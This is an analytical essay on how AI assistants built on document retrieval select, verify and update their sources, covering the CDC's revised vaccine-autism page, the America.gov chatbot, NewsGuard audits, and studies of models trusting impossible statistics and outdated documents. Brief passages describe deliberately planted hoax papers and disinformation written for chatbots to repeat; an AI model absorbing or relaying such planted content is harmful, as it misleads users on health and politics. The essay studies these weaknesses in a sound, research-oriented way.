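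Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues instead that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range or saying that something is possible. Hardly any chance of error then remains, so they don't need to weigh its consequences. An assistant can often do the same by attributing a recommendation and stating the judgment behind it. On alcohol, it could say that the UK advises no more than 14 units a week and accepts a lifetime risk of about 1%, whereas Canada estimates that drinkers reach that risk at about 10 units a week and calls any amount above that increasingly high risk. This takes one sentence and lets the user decide whether 1% is a lot.

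Betz's reply is the more useful one for an assistant, but it only works with the right documents. A model can't mention Canada's threshold if the corpus contains only the UK's, and it can't attribute a passage whose source is missing. An answer that qualifies everything may also leave someone who needs to decide tonight no better off. Katie Steele argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that advisers who have to fit their beliefs into a few standard categories can't avoid value judgments, because they must decide which way to round. An assistant that has to summarise a 100-page report in three sentences can't avoid them either.

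Neither reply helps much with curation, because a document is either in the corpus or not. Tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a warning label on a weak document may do little to soften that choice, and the top-k cutoff again either includes or excludes each passage. Operators can make the answers more cautious, but Rudner's argument still applies to their choice of documents.

### Can a corpus be neutral?

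One view is that curation is ordinary quality control. Medical journals reject most of what they receive, and few people would call a pharmacology textbook biased for omitting homeopathy. People consult experts because the experts have already discarded the bad material. If an operator sets its standards in advance and applies them without looking at the conclusions, the result may favour one side because that side has better evidence. If that counted as bias, the word would no longer distinguish a careful collection from propaganda.

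This argument is convincing when experts agree about what makes evidence good. It rules out a claim that alcohol cures cancer without any discussion of values. It is weaker when the dispute is about the standards themselves, as in gender medicine, where the sides disagree about how much benefit doctors must prove before treating a distressed teenager. A standard of evidence also can't settle whether a 1% lifetime risk is acceptable.

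A second view holds that no corpus is neutral, and that claiming neutrality does harm because it discourages people from examining how sources were selected. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum made this case about search engines in *Shaping the Web* (2000), arguing that they systematically favoured some sites and excluded others, partly by design and partly by accident, and that the favoured sites tended to be popular and wealthy. They did not expect the market to correct this, since users wouldn't notice the absence of pages they had never heard of. They called for search engines to disclose their rules and for designers to take the values at stake into account.

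Their argument applies more strongly to an assistant, which gives one answer instead of a list of results. The problem is less serious for Magisterium AI, because users can at least tell from its name whose teaching they are getting, than for a general assistant that appears to speak for nobody in particular. But if no corpus is neutral, a critic of a specific corpus also has to show what it leaves out and why that material should have been included.

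Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend a third view in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They borrow the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A system can't be completely neutral, but it can come closer by presenting several reasonable views or being open about its leanings. Giving users a choice of systems with different leanings can also help. Each method has drawbacks, including refusing to answer, which avoids taking sides but leaves the user without information that may be important.

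This is the most practical of the three views because it lets us compare corpora. A corpus with the UK, Canadian and American advice on alcohol, plus HIQA's estimates, is more neutral than one with any single document because users can learn from it that the limits depend on a choice. This is true even though someone still had to choose the four documents. The view's weak point is the word "reasonable", since whoever decides which views are reasonable enough to present has much the same power as a curator who decides which documents to admit.

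### False balance

Including every view would avoid that decision, but it can mislead people about what experts think. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural causes alone explain it. Another 35% covered both but emphasised the human contribution, and only 6% presented the human contribution alone. Scientists had by then largely agreed that humans were contributing. By following a professional norm of balance, the journalists made a small minority look like half of the field.

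An assistant can give a minority position too much weight when its instructions ask for both sides. Even without such instructions, a retriever may choose one passage for a position that thousands of researchers hold and one for a position that a handful hold. An assistant could correct this by giving each side space in proportion to its support, as Wikipedia's rule of due weight requires. Experiments on balanced corpora suggest this is hard to do, because copies of the same claim can outweigh better sources.

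Giving each view space in proportion to its support also requires someone to measure that support. For the causes of global warming, a curator can count climate scientists or their published papers and get much the same result. For gender medicine, counting American medical associations favours access to treatment, while counting recent national evidence reviews favours restriction. Each side can call an evenly divided answer false balance and cite an expert body that agrees.

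An operator can reduce the problem by having the assistant treat claims about the evidence separately from recommendations about treatment. The documents agree enough about how certain the evidence is for an assistant to state that long-term studies are few and that most reviewers rate the evidence as weak. When the question is whether to treat a particular teenager, the assistant can attribute each recommendation and explain which error the organisation behind it most wants to avoid. Averaging the recommendations into a single moderate-sounding one would produce advice that none of these organisations supports.

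## Who checks that the sources are right?

Some documents are wrong whatever the reader's values. The publisher, the operator, a company that rates publishers, the language model or the user could catch the error, but each usually checks something narrower than whether the document is true. Publishers have editors or reviewers, whose standards vary. Operators mostly choose publishers and then trust them, as OpenEvidence does when it adds new journal articles within a day. Rating companies score whole websites, and models respond largely to how a text is presented. Users can follow a link to the source.

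### Tests that an error can pass

Operators do test their assistants, but the common tests measure faithfulness. Ragas, a widely used open-source toolkit for testing RAG systems, has a language model split an answer into claims and check each one against the retrieved passages:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

An error in the corpus doesn't lower this score. In one experiment, researchers invented an eye condition, supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put out papers about it. The papers named a non-existent university and contained the line "this entire paper is made up", but within weeks chatbots were describing the condition as real, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. An answer that repeated five claims from those papers would score five out of five, while one that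 correctly said the condition doesn't exist would score zero, unless the system had also retrieved the line admitting the hoax.

Ragas can also compare an answer with a reference answer, which tests correctness if the reference is right. But if whoever writes the reference works from the same documents as the assistant, an error in those documents can end up in both answers, as with GOV.UK Chat.

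Models catch some false claims. In a *Lancet* study reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the most reliable chatbot accepted just over 10% of fabricated medical claims and the worst accepted more than half, though developers have since updated many of the models. Some publishers write text specifically for assistants to find and repeat, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described.

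### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An operator can avoid hoaxes and obscure websites by admitting only established institutions. This works only as long as the institutions stay reliable.

For years the CDC told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced its page on the subject. The new version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, opens by saying that this statement "is not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that no research has ruled out a link between autism and the vaccines given to babies. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., campaigned against vaccines for years before taking office.

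The agency says it made the change because of the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It argues that the old statement broke this law because no study had shown that the vaccines given in the first year of life, such as those against hepatitis B and whooping cough, do not cause autism. It quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Andrew Nixon, the department's communications director, told CBS News that the change was "a common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science".

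Scientists and doctors overwhelmingly rejected the CDC's revised web page on autism and vaccines. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link between the two. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* also cites a 2019 study of more than 657,000 children that found no link with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. FactCheck.org headlined its article *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. Bill Cassidy, the Republican doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee, wrote that childhood vaccines "will not cause autism" and that any statement to the contrary was wrong, KFF Health News reported.

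The CDC's argument depends on an impossible standard of proof. No study can rule out every possible effect of a vaccine, so by this standard the agency could never call any vaccine safe in any respect. Rudner's point about the consequences of error also applies here, because demanding more proof of safety does harm if parents skip vaccines and children catch measles.

However, many of the page's individual facts are accurate, including the quotation from the 2012 review. The problem is mostly which facts it includes and stresses. Federal reviews found strong evidence that the MMR vaccine is not associated with autism, and the CDC mentions this but dismisses the studies behind it as flawed. The CDC also acknowledges that a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but then picks out a figure from the supplement that shows a higher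 risk of Asperger's syndrome in one group of children. Eric Fombonne, a psychiatrist who studies autism, accused the page's writers of cherry-picking in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). A checker who verified the page one fact at a time could miss most of this selective use of evidence.

The wording affects readers. In an experiment published in *Science*, 2,989 American adults read either the old statement, the new one or neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new statement judged vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get recommended ones and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. They knew they were reading the CDC's words, and nobody has shown that an assistant's paraphrase has the same effect.

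### Trusting a source by its address

Many systems and people decide whether to trust a page by the site it is on. A rule that admits everything on cdc.gov would have admitted the new page, published under the same agency's name, on the crawler's next visit. A rule that ranks newer documents higher, meant to deal with outdated sources, would have put the new page above the accurate version it replaced.

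The page's layout creates another problem for retrieval. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*" still stands above text that disputes it. According to the asterisked note at the bottom, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at the headings and attaches the headings to each passage. Applied to this page, that method would store the heading with text that contradicts it. The note would end up in the last passage, after a section on planned research, where a search might never find it.

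Excluding the whole CDC site would be a crude fix. Maureen Durkin, a population health scientist, told The Transmitter that apart from the vaccine update, most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate and helpful. David Mandell, a professor of psychiatry, said that the public can't trust what the agency puts out, even though highly qualified scientists still work there. Whether an operator removes one page or thousands would depend on which of them it agrees with.

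Another option is to rely on different institutions. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2025) told its community to use the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Public Health Association and several other organisations instead of the CDC. An operator could curate a similar list, but an operator whose stated policy is to use official sources would have to abandon that policy or explain the exception.

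Operators could also use software to compare each new version of a page with the stored one and send important reversals to a human reviewer before the assistant uses them. A change from "vaccines do not cause autism" to its opposite would be easy to detect. The reviewer would still need to check whether the change reflected new evidence, because agencies also reverse their advice for good reasons. In this case, the reviewer could have found out quickly by asking what new study had prompted the change, since the CDC's main complaint was about studies that nobody had done.

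### The US government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Joe Gebbia, who led its development, said that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok had assisted (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). President Trump presented it as a replacement for searching through tens of thousands of government websites.

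A government runs both the assistant and the agencies whose pages the assistant relies on, so the operator has little independence from the publisher. GOV.UK Chat has the same structure, but the government is usually the authority on taxes or passports, while it is not the authority on the effects of a vaccine.

Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients "a second opinion" better informed than any doctor, but a chatbot limited to his department's agencies can hardly give a second opinion on their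 advice.

The changed page on autism is among America.gov's official sources, so a chatbot answer that repeated it would still come from an official source, as users were promised. But the same department's research agency has published reviews that found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism. The answer a parent gets could depend on which of these documents the retriever ranks higher, or on what the model learned in training. Counting right and wrong answers can't show what caused an error. To show that the changed page caused one, a tester would have to find an answer that cites the page and repeats its claim, then ask the same question with the page removed, which only the operator can do.

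The chatbot's political answers also show that an assistant restricted to official sources won't always give the answers officials prefer. At first America.gov contradicted several of Trump's claims, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within hours it stopped answering some political questions, although it continued to debunk other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The speed suggests that someone changed the instructions or added a filter, since rewriting the government pages would have taken longer. An operator can evidently check answers quickly when it wants to, though in this case the change removed accurate answers.

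### Ratings as outsourced checking

An operator that can't assess thousands of publishers can buy ratings from a company that does. NewsGuard, whose reliability scores DeVerna and colleagues used, sells such ratings and also audits chatbots.

A September 2026 audit examined what seven chatbots cite when people ask about American elections. The auditors built the prompts around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

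Readers can't easily tell from the names which sites are partisan. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, which reported who was behind them, is a local news outlet with no connection to *The Alaska Independent*. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

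| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Claude and Copilot differ by a single answer. The 48.2% also isn't an estimate of how often partisan sites turn up in ordinary election answers, because NewsGuard chose prompts that involved those sites. The stronger finding is that 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site gave no indication that it was partisan.

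Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The two figures add up to the total, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. An open corpus generally favours whoever publishes most, so the gap could arise even if the chatbots don't prefer the left.

NewsGuard profits from concern about this problem because it sells a browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month and has displayed its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. Its analysts wrote the audit for *Politico*, which did not repeat the test. The audit measured which sites the chatbots cited, not whether their answers were false, and a site with partisan owners can still be accurate.

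Many American conservatives make a broader accusation, that NewsGuard marks down right-wing outlets and steers advertisers away from them. Brendan Carr, who soon afterwards became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made this case in a November 2024 letter to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft that called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nine published criteria to every site, including whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners.

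Some evidence supports the raters. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a measure that combines several organisations' reliability ratings of the same sites, and they note that the organisations broadly agreed. If NewsGuard's scores follow the same pattern, they are unlikely to be just one company's opinion. But the raters could still share a bias. The critics are also right that a rating gains power when a large platform adopts it, because a publisher with a low score may disappear from answers that millions of people read. Wikipedia's editors argue about their source ratings in public, whereas a company's customers normally buy the finished scores.

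Even an unbiased rating is limited because it applies to a whole site. A high score for the CDC would cover both its accurate pages on autism and the changed one.

In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated foreign propaganda less often than search engines did. This is compatible with the election audit, because a model may reject a claim it can identify as false but fail to detect or disclose that a political group owns a site. A model also has another chance to discard a bad page when it writes its answer, whereas a search engine mainly ranks pages.

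How well an assistant checks its sources depends on what else is available. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the different sources and systems the tools use in each language. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found a larger gap between developers. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. But the Chinese chatbots often failed by declining to answer, so the 53% doesn't measure how often they spread falsehoods.

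### Can the model check its own sources?

In tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a news site's reliability barely affected how much a model changed its answer. If models could judge reliability themselves, operators would depend less on ratings and lists of approved sites. The researchers also measured truth discernment, a model's tendency to change its answer more when the new claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was.

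The models also performed near chance on this. Newer and larger ones did better, but they were no better at favouring reliable sites. They may be getting better at recognising false claims because they know more, which wouldn't help with claims about things they haven't learned.

The researchers also surveyed 299 American users of language models, matched to the population by age and sex. Most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. Most also said that they would trust and use a model less if it didn't. But people who agree that reliability should count may disagree sharply about whose ratings the model should use. An American who distrusts Kennedy's CDC and one who distrusts the American Academy of Pediatrics could both have given these answers.

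Models could avoid that question by examining the evidence instead of the publisher's reputation. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether they do. Each trial presented a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source backed its estimate with statistics that were sometimes impossible.

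In one version, an analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, and for a sample of this size its width should be about

$$2\times1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2400}}\approx 3.5\text{ percentage points}$$

The reported interval was 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. When the six models reviewed this kind of claim on its own, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. But the best model caught a subtler impossible statistic in a marketing example only 23% of the time.

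Pradhan and Goley then measured how far one source pulled a model's estimate away from the others. If *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* the source's figure and *c* the average of the others, the source's influence is

$$\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}$$

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted this source's figure. In one trial the others averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, again with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, but still estimated 52% to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

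Across the trials, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of methods raised a source's influence on the models about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. But technical jargon that made no sense for the subject had little influence. The models seem to respond to whether a method sounds appropriate, but not to whether the numbers fit it.

To look for an explanation, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell valid statistics from impossible ones using the internal activity of two of the models. The classifiers scored 0.87 and 0.88 on average (0.5 is chance) when a claim appeared alone, but the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56 when it appeared among other sources. The models apparently process the information needed to spot the error when the claim is alone, but largely lose it when other sources are present.

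Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism instead of better judgment, but their figures are more encouraging than this conclusion suggests.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | With checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
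| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The checklist made the Claude Opus and Sonnet models more sceptical of valid statistics, as the researchers say, but it also helped all six models tell good evidence from bad. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Operators couldn't rely on such a checklist, because they would have to know in advance which flaws to list. All six models are older than the current frontier models, and stronger ones may do better.

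The difference between the two settings suggests that operators should have a model review each document on its own before it enters the corpus, instead of relying on the model to notice problems while writing an answer. This would produce many false alarms, since the models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed. A person would have to sort the results, which is feasible for a few thousand documents but not for the open web.

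Such a review would catch impossible numbers more easily than one-sided selection, which was the main fault of the CDC's page. Gounder's *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience* describes a similar weakness in a report on the supposed link between vaccines and autism. The report had no new data, cited numerous papers from predatory publishers and didn't explain how its studies were chosen. Yet its length, numbers and jargon "gave it the look of authority", which also influenced the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

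### What users can check

The user has the last chance to catch an error, but often has the least time and knowledge to do it. Consumer Reports advises people with health questions to tell the chatbot to use only major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals. It advises them to then follow the links to check that the sources are trustworthy and the summary is accurate, and to talk to a doctor about what they find.

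The first step would keep out many bad sources, but it would let in the CDC's page on autism. A parent who followed the link would find a real government page that matched the answer. In the election audit, a voter who followed the link would find what looks like a local newspaper. Checking the link reveals an invented citation or a careless summary, but to find out that the source itself is wrong, the user needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first. A doctor can be that second source, unless the doctor looks up the answer in an assistant that uses the same documents.

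## What happens when the sources go out of date?

A document can pass every check when it enters a corpus and still mislead people a year later. The simplest cause is that the facts change. An article describing SpaceX as a private company was accurate until the company sold shares to the public in June 2026.

Guidance goes out of date when the organization that issued it replaces it. Until January 2026, the US government advised men to have no more than two drinks a day. A page with that limit is now the wrong source for someone deciding how much to drink, though it is still the right source for a question about what the government used to advise.

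A paper retracted for fraud or serious error differs from one that has gone out of date, because the journal is telling readers that they should never have relied on the findings. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, so a corpus limited to leading journals could have included the paper for twelve years before the retraction.

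A text's vocabulary or moral outlook can also become outdated while its facts remain accurate. In 2010 the US Congress replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws. A survey from the 1980s may contain sound data under the old term, and an assistant that draws on it may repeat the term. The assistant may also miss the survey if the question uses the new term, since retrievers favour literal matches. People disagree about when an outlook is out of date. Magisterium AI's library includes centuries-old texts whose teaching the Catholic Church largely regards as permanent, while a secular editor might label them as history.

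### How fast medical evidence ages

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 systematic reviews and looked for later evidence important enough to affect treatment decisions, such as a newly discovered harm or a trial that changed the estimated benefit by half. Such evidence appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews and within 5.5 years for half of them. For 7%, it already existed when the review came out.

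Martínez García and colleagues (2014) did a similar study of recommendations in Spanish clinical guidelines and found that about one in five was out of date after three years. These rates don't carry over to other fields. Much tax guidance, for instance, goes out of date all at once, on the first day of a new tax year.

### Outdated documents and correct answers

Operators use retrieval partly because a model's training goes out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied the opposite problem, in which a model knows the current answer but abandons it after reading an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals, cases where official sources once supported one answer and now support another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms.

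One reversal from their introduction shows how this can happen. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It overruled that decision in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Suppose someone now asks a model whose training data covers *Loper Bright* whether courts must accept such a reading. Without retrieval, the model would answer no. But the retriever supplies a 2015 guide to administrative law, which was right when it came out, and the model changes its answer to yes.

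The researchers call this stale-document poisoning, though nobody has tampered with the document. They measure it as

$$P=\frac{\text{correct answers lost after reading the outdated document}}{\text{questions answered correctly without it}}$$

A model that never learned the current answer doesn't affect this rate. Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, was reportedly trained on data that ends in December 2023, so it would probably get the *Chevron* question wrong with or without the guide.

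On the medical questions, an outdated document made Llama 3.1 8B change 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen2.5 7B 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each model had only about 50 eligible questions, but the instruction turned 19 right answers wrong for each model and corrected none.

A model that repeats the old advice under that instruction is doing as instructed, so the higher rates partly measure how well models follow instructions. The higher rates still matter because operators write instructions like this, as GDS does for GOV.UK Chat. If an outdated page stays in the index, the instruction removes one of the few ways the assistant could avoid repeating it.

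With the instruction in place, the share of correct answers lost varied a good deal by field:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer, and in medicine they did worse. OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on platform rules. The samples outside medicine are small, but they suggest the medical rate doesn't apply to every subject. This may be because an old treatment recommendation still sounds plausible, while a model's training data may include thousands of complaints from programmers about a command that no longer works.

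Each "document" was also a single line that gave a year and a recommendation. A real guideline has more text, which could make it more persuasive or give the model more clues to its age.

When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models up-to-date medical documents, no correct answer became wrong, and the models fixed 97% to 100% of the answers they had not got right on their own. But the models also followed outdated documents, so the benefit of retrieval depended on which kind they were given.

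Outdated sources pose the greatest risk for recent changes. On 33 medical reversals that had been settled for years, all twelve models in the main comparison answered at least 88% of questions correctly without any document. On 87 recent reversals, they scored between 61% and 90%. The two sets used different questions, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. But if models are less accurate on recent changes, they depend more on the corpus when it is most likely to contain the old version.

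### Publication dates and end dates

An obvious remedy is to show the model when each document appeared. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals with a clear end date. They gave four models the same question and the same old evidence twice, changing only the supposed date of the question. The evidence still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. In the *Chevron* example, the 2015 guide would support the right answer in March 2024 and the wrong one in March 2025.

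The score is the rate at which a model gave the old answer on the earlier date minus the rate at which it did so on the later date. A score of 1 means the model always switched at the right time, and 0 means the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in prose | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
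| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Even the large models hardly changed their answers when they were given only publication dates. This is partly reasonable, since a publication date doesn't show when advice stops applying, and some guidance from 1990 has outlasted guidance from last year. The large models switched their answers almost every time once they were told in the prompt when the evidence stopped applying.

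When a source gives an explicit end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Consistent with this, the researchers found that some of the components that carried the effect in the two large models also helped with ordinary date comparisons and numerical thresholds. The models are from 2024, so newer ones may infer more from dates alone. But a model can't infer that a rule has ended from a document written before anyone knew it would end, so somebody has to add that information later.

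Asking a model whether a document looks outdated is unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate test where it answered questions using the outdated documents, it still gave the old recommendation in 32 of 53 cases.

### Ranking newer documents higher

An operator can also try to keep outdated passages from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that averaged a document's similarity to the question with its recency, then added a small bonus:

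$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{bonus}}{10}$$

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 1 if the text explicitly mentions superseding something and 0 otherwise. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones.

With accurate dates, re-ranking cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, to between 53% and 61%. The formula may explain why it didn't fall further. In an index that covers 40 years, a replacement published four years after the original gains only 0.5 × 4/40 = 0.05 points over it, and a slightly closer match in the original's wording can cancel that gain.

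A stricter recency rule worked better in an early test where the current document carried the right date, reducing GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none. But when the researchers supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

### Old and new versions together

*Stale-Document Poisoning* mostly deals with superseded guidance. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built an earlier benchmark, *HoH*, on ordinary facts that change. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used software to find sentences whose facts had changed. Language models then turned the changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine held both versions of the articles, as the web often does.

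The researchers scored each answer 1 if it was right, 0 if it was "I don't know" and −1 if it was wrong. A model whose answers are 60% right, 20% "I don't know" and 20% wrong therefore scores 40%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7%, Llama 3.1 8B 40.0% and Qwen2.5 7B 29.9%.

When the search returned an outdated passage alongside the current one, scores were at least 20% lower than with the current passage alone. Outdated passages on their own were worse than no relevant passage, because they led the models to give confident wrong answers, whereas models without a relevant passage tended to respond "I don't know".

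The models did this even though Ouyang and colleagues told them the current date, showed them when each document had last changed, instructed them to prefer the most current information and had the search engine favour newer pages. This result agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that dates alone have little effect. It also means that adding a new page to a corpus isn't enough if the old one stays in it unmarked.

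### Retracted papers

A retraction notice is usually a separate document from the paper it retracts. Even if the publisher stamps "retracted" on the first page, a system that splits the paper into passages may store the paper's findings without the stamp, and copies on other websites may never be stamped.

In *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. The tools were not reliably filtering out retracted papers, but because the questions were based on such papers, the counts don't show how often ordinary questions lead to one. Consensus then added better retraction data, and in a later test it cited only 5 of the papers.

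That improvement came from the corpus, which is encouraging because retraction data is easy to get. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, has offered the Retraction Watch database for free since 2023. An operator can check every paper in its corpus against that database.

Models don't seem to flag retracted or unreliable papers on their own. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had other known problems, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and a current model with web search could find a paper's status, but only if it searched for it.

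### Overruled cases

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for more than a century by using citators, which list how later courts have treated each case. An assistant may still fail to use that information. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the constitutional standard for abortion regulations, it gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis, which makes the tool, also publishes Shepard's, the best-known American citator, so the company already had the information missing from the answer.

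Models also have trouble working out from the opinions which case overruled which. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this with 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. The models did worse on older cases than on modern ones, and in open-ended tasks they sometimes described relationships that the cases' dates made impossible. A citator entry would make that reasoning unnecessary, much as a stated end date did for the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

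Deleting every overruled case would cause other problems. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said it did not call into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. A lawyer who needs to understand one of those decisions still has to read about the old doctrine.

### Grokipedia's halted updates

Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, launched in October 2025. The company's model, Grok, writes articles and decides which suggested edits to accept. By February 2026, Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, Columbia Journalism Review reported. For the first few months, Grok typically decided on a suggestion about three minutes after it was submitted.

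Grokipedia then stopped making decisions on suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had sold shares on June 12. Other users had already suggested it, some the day after the sale, and were still waiting for a decision.

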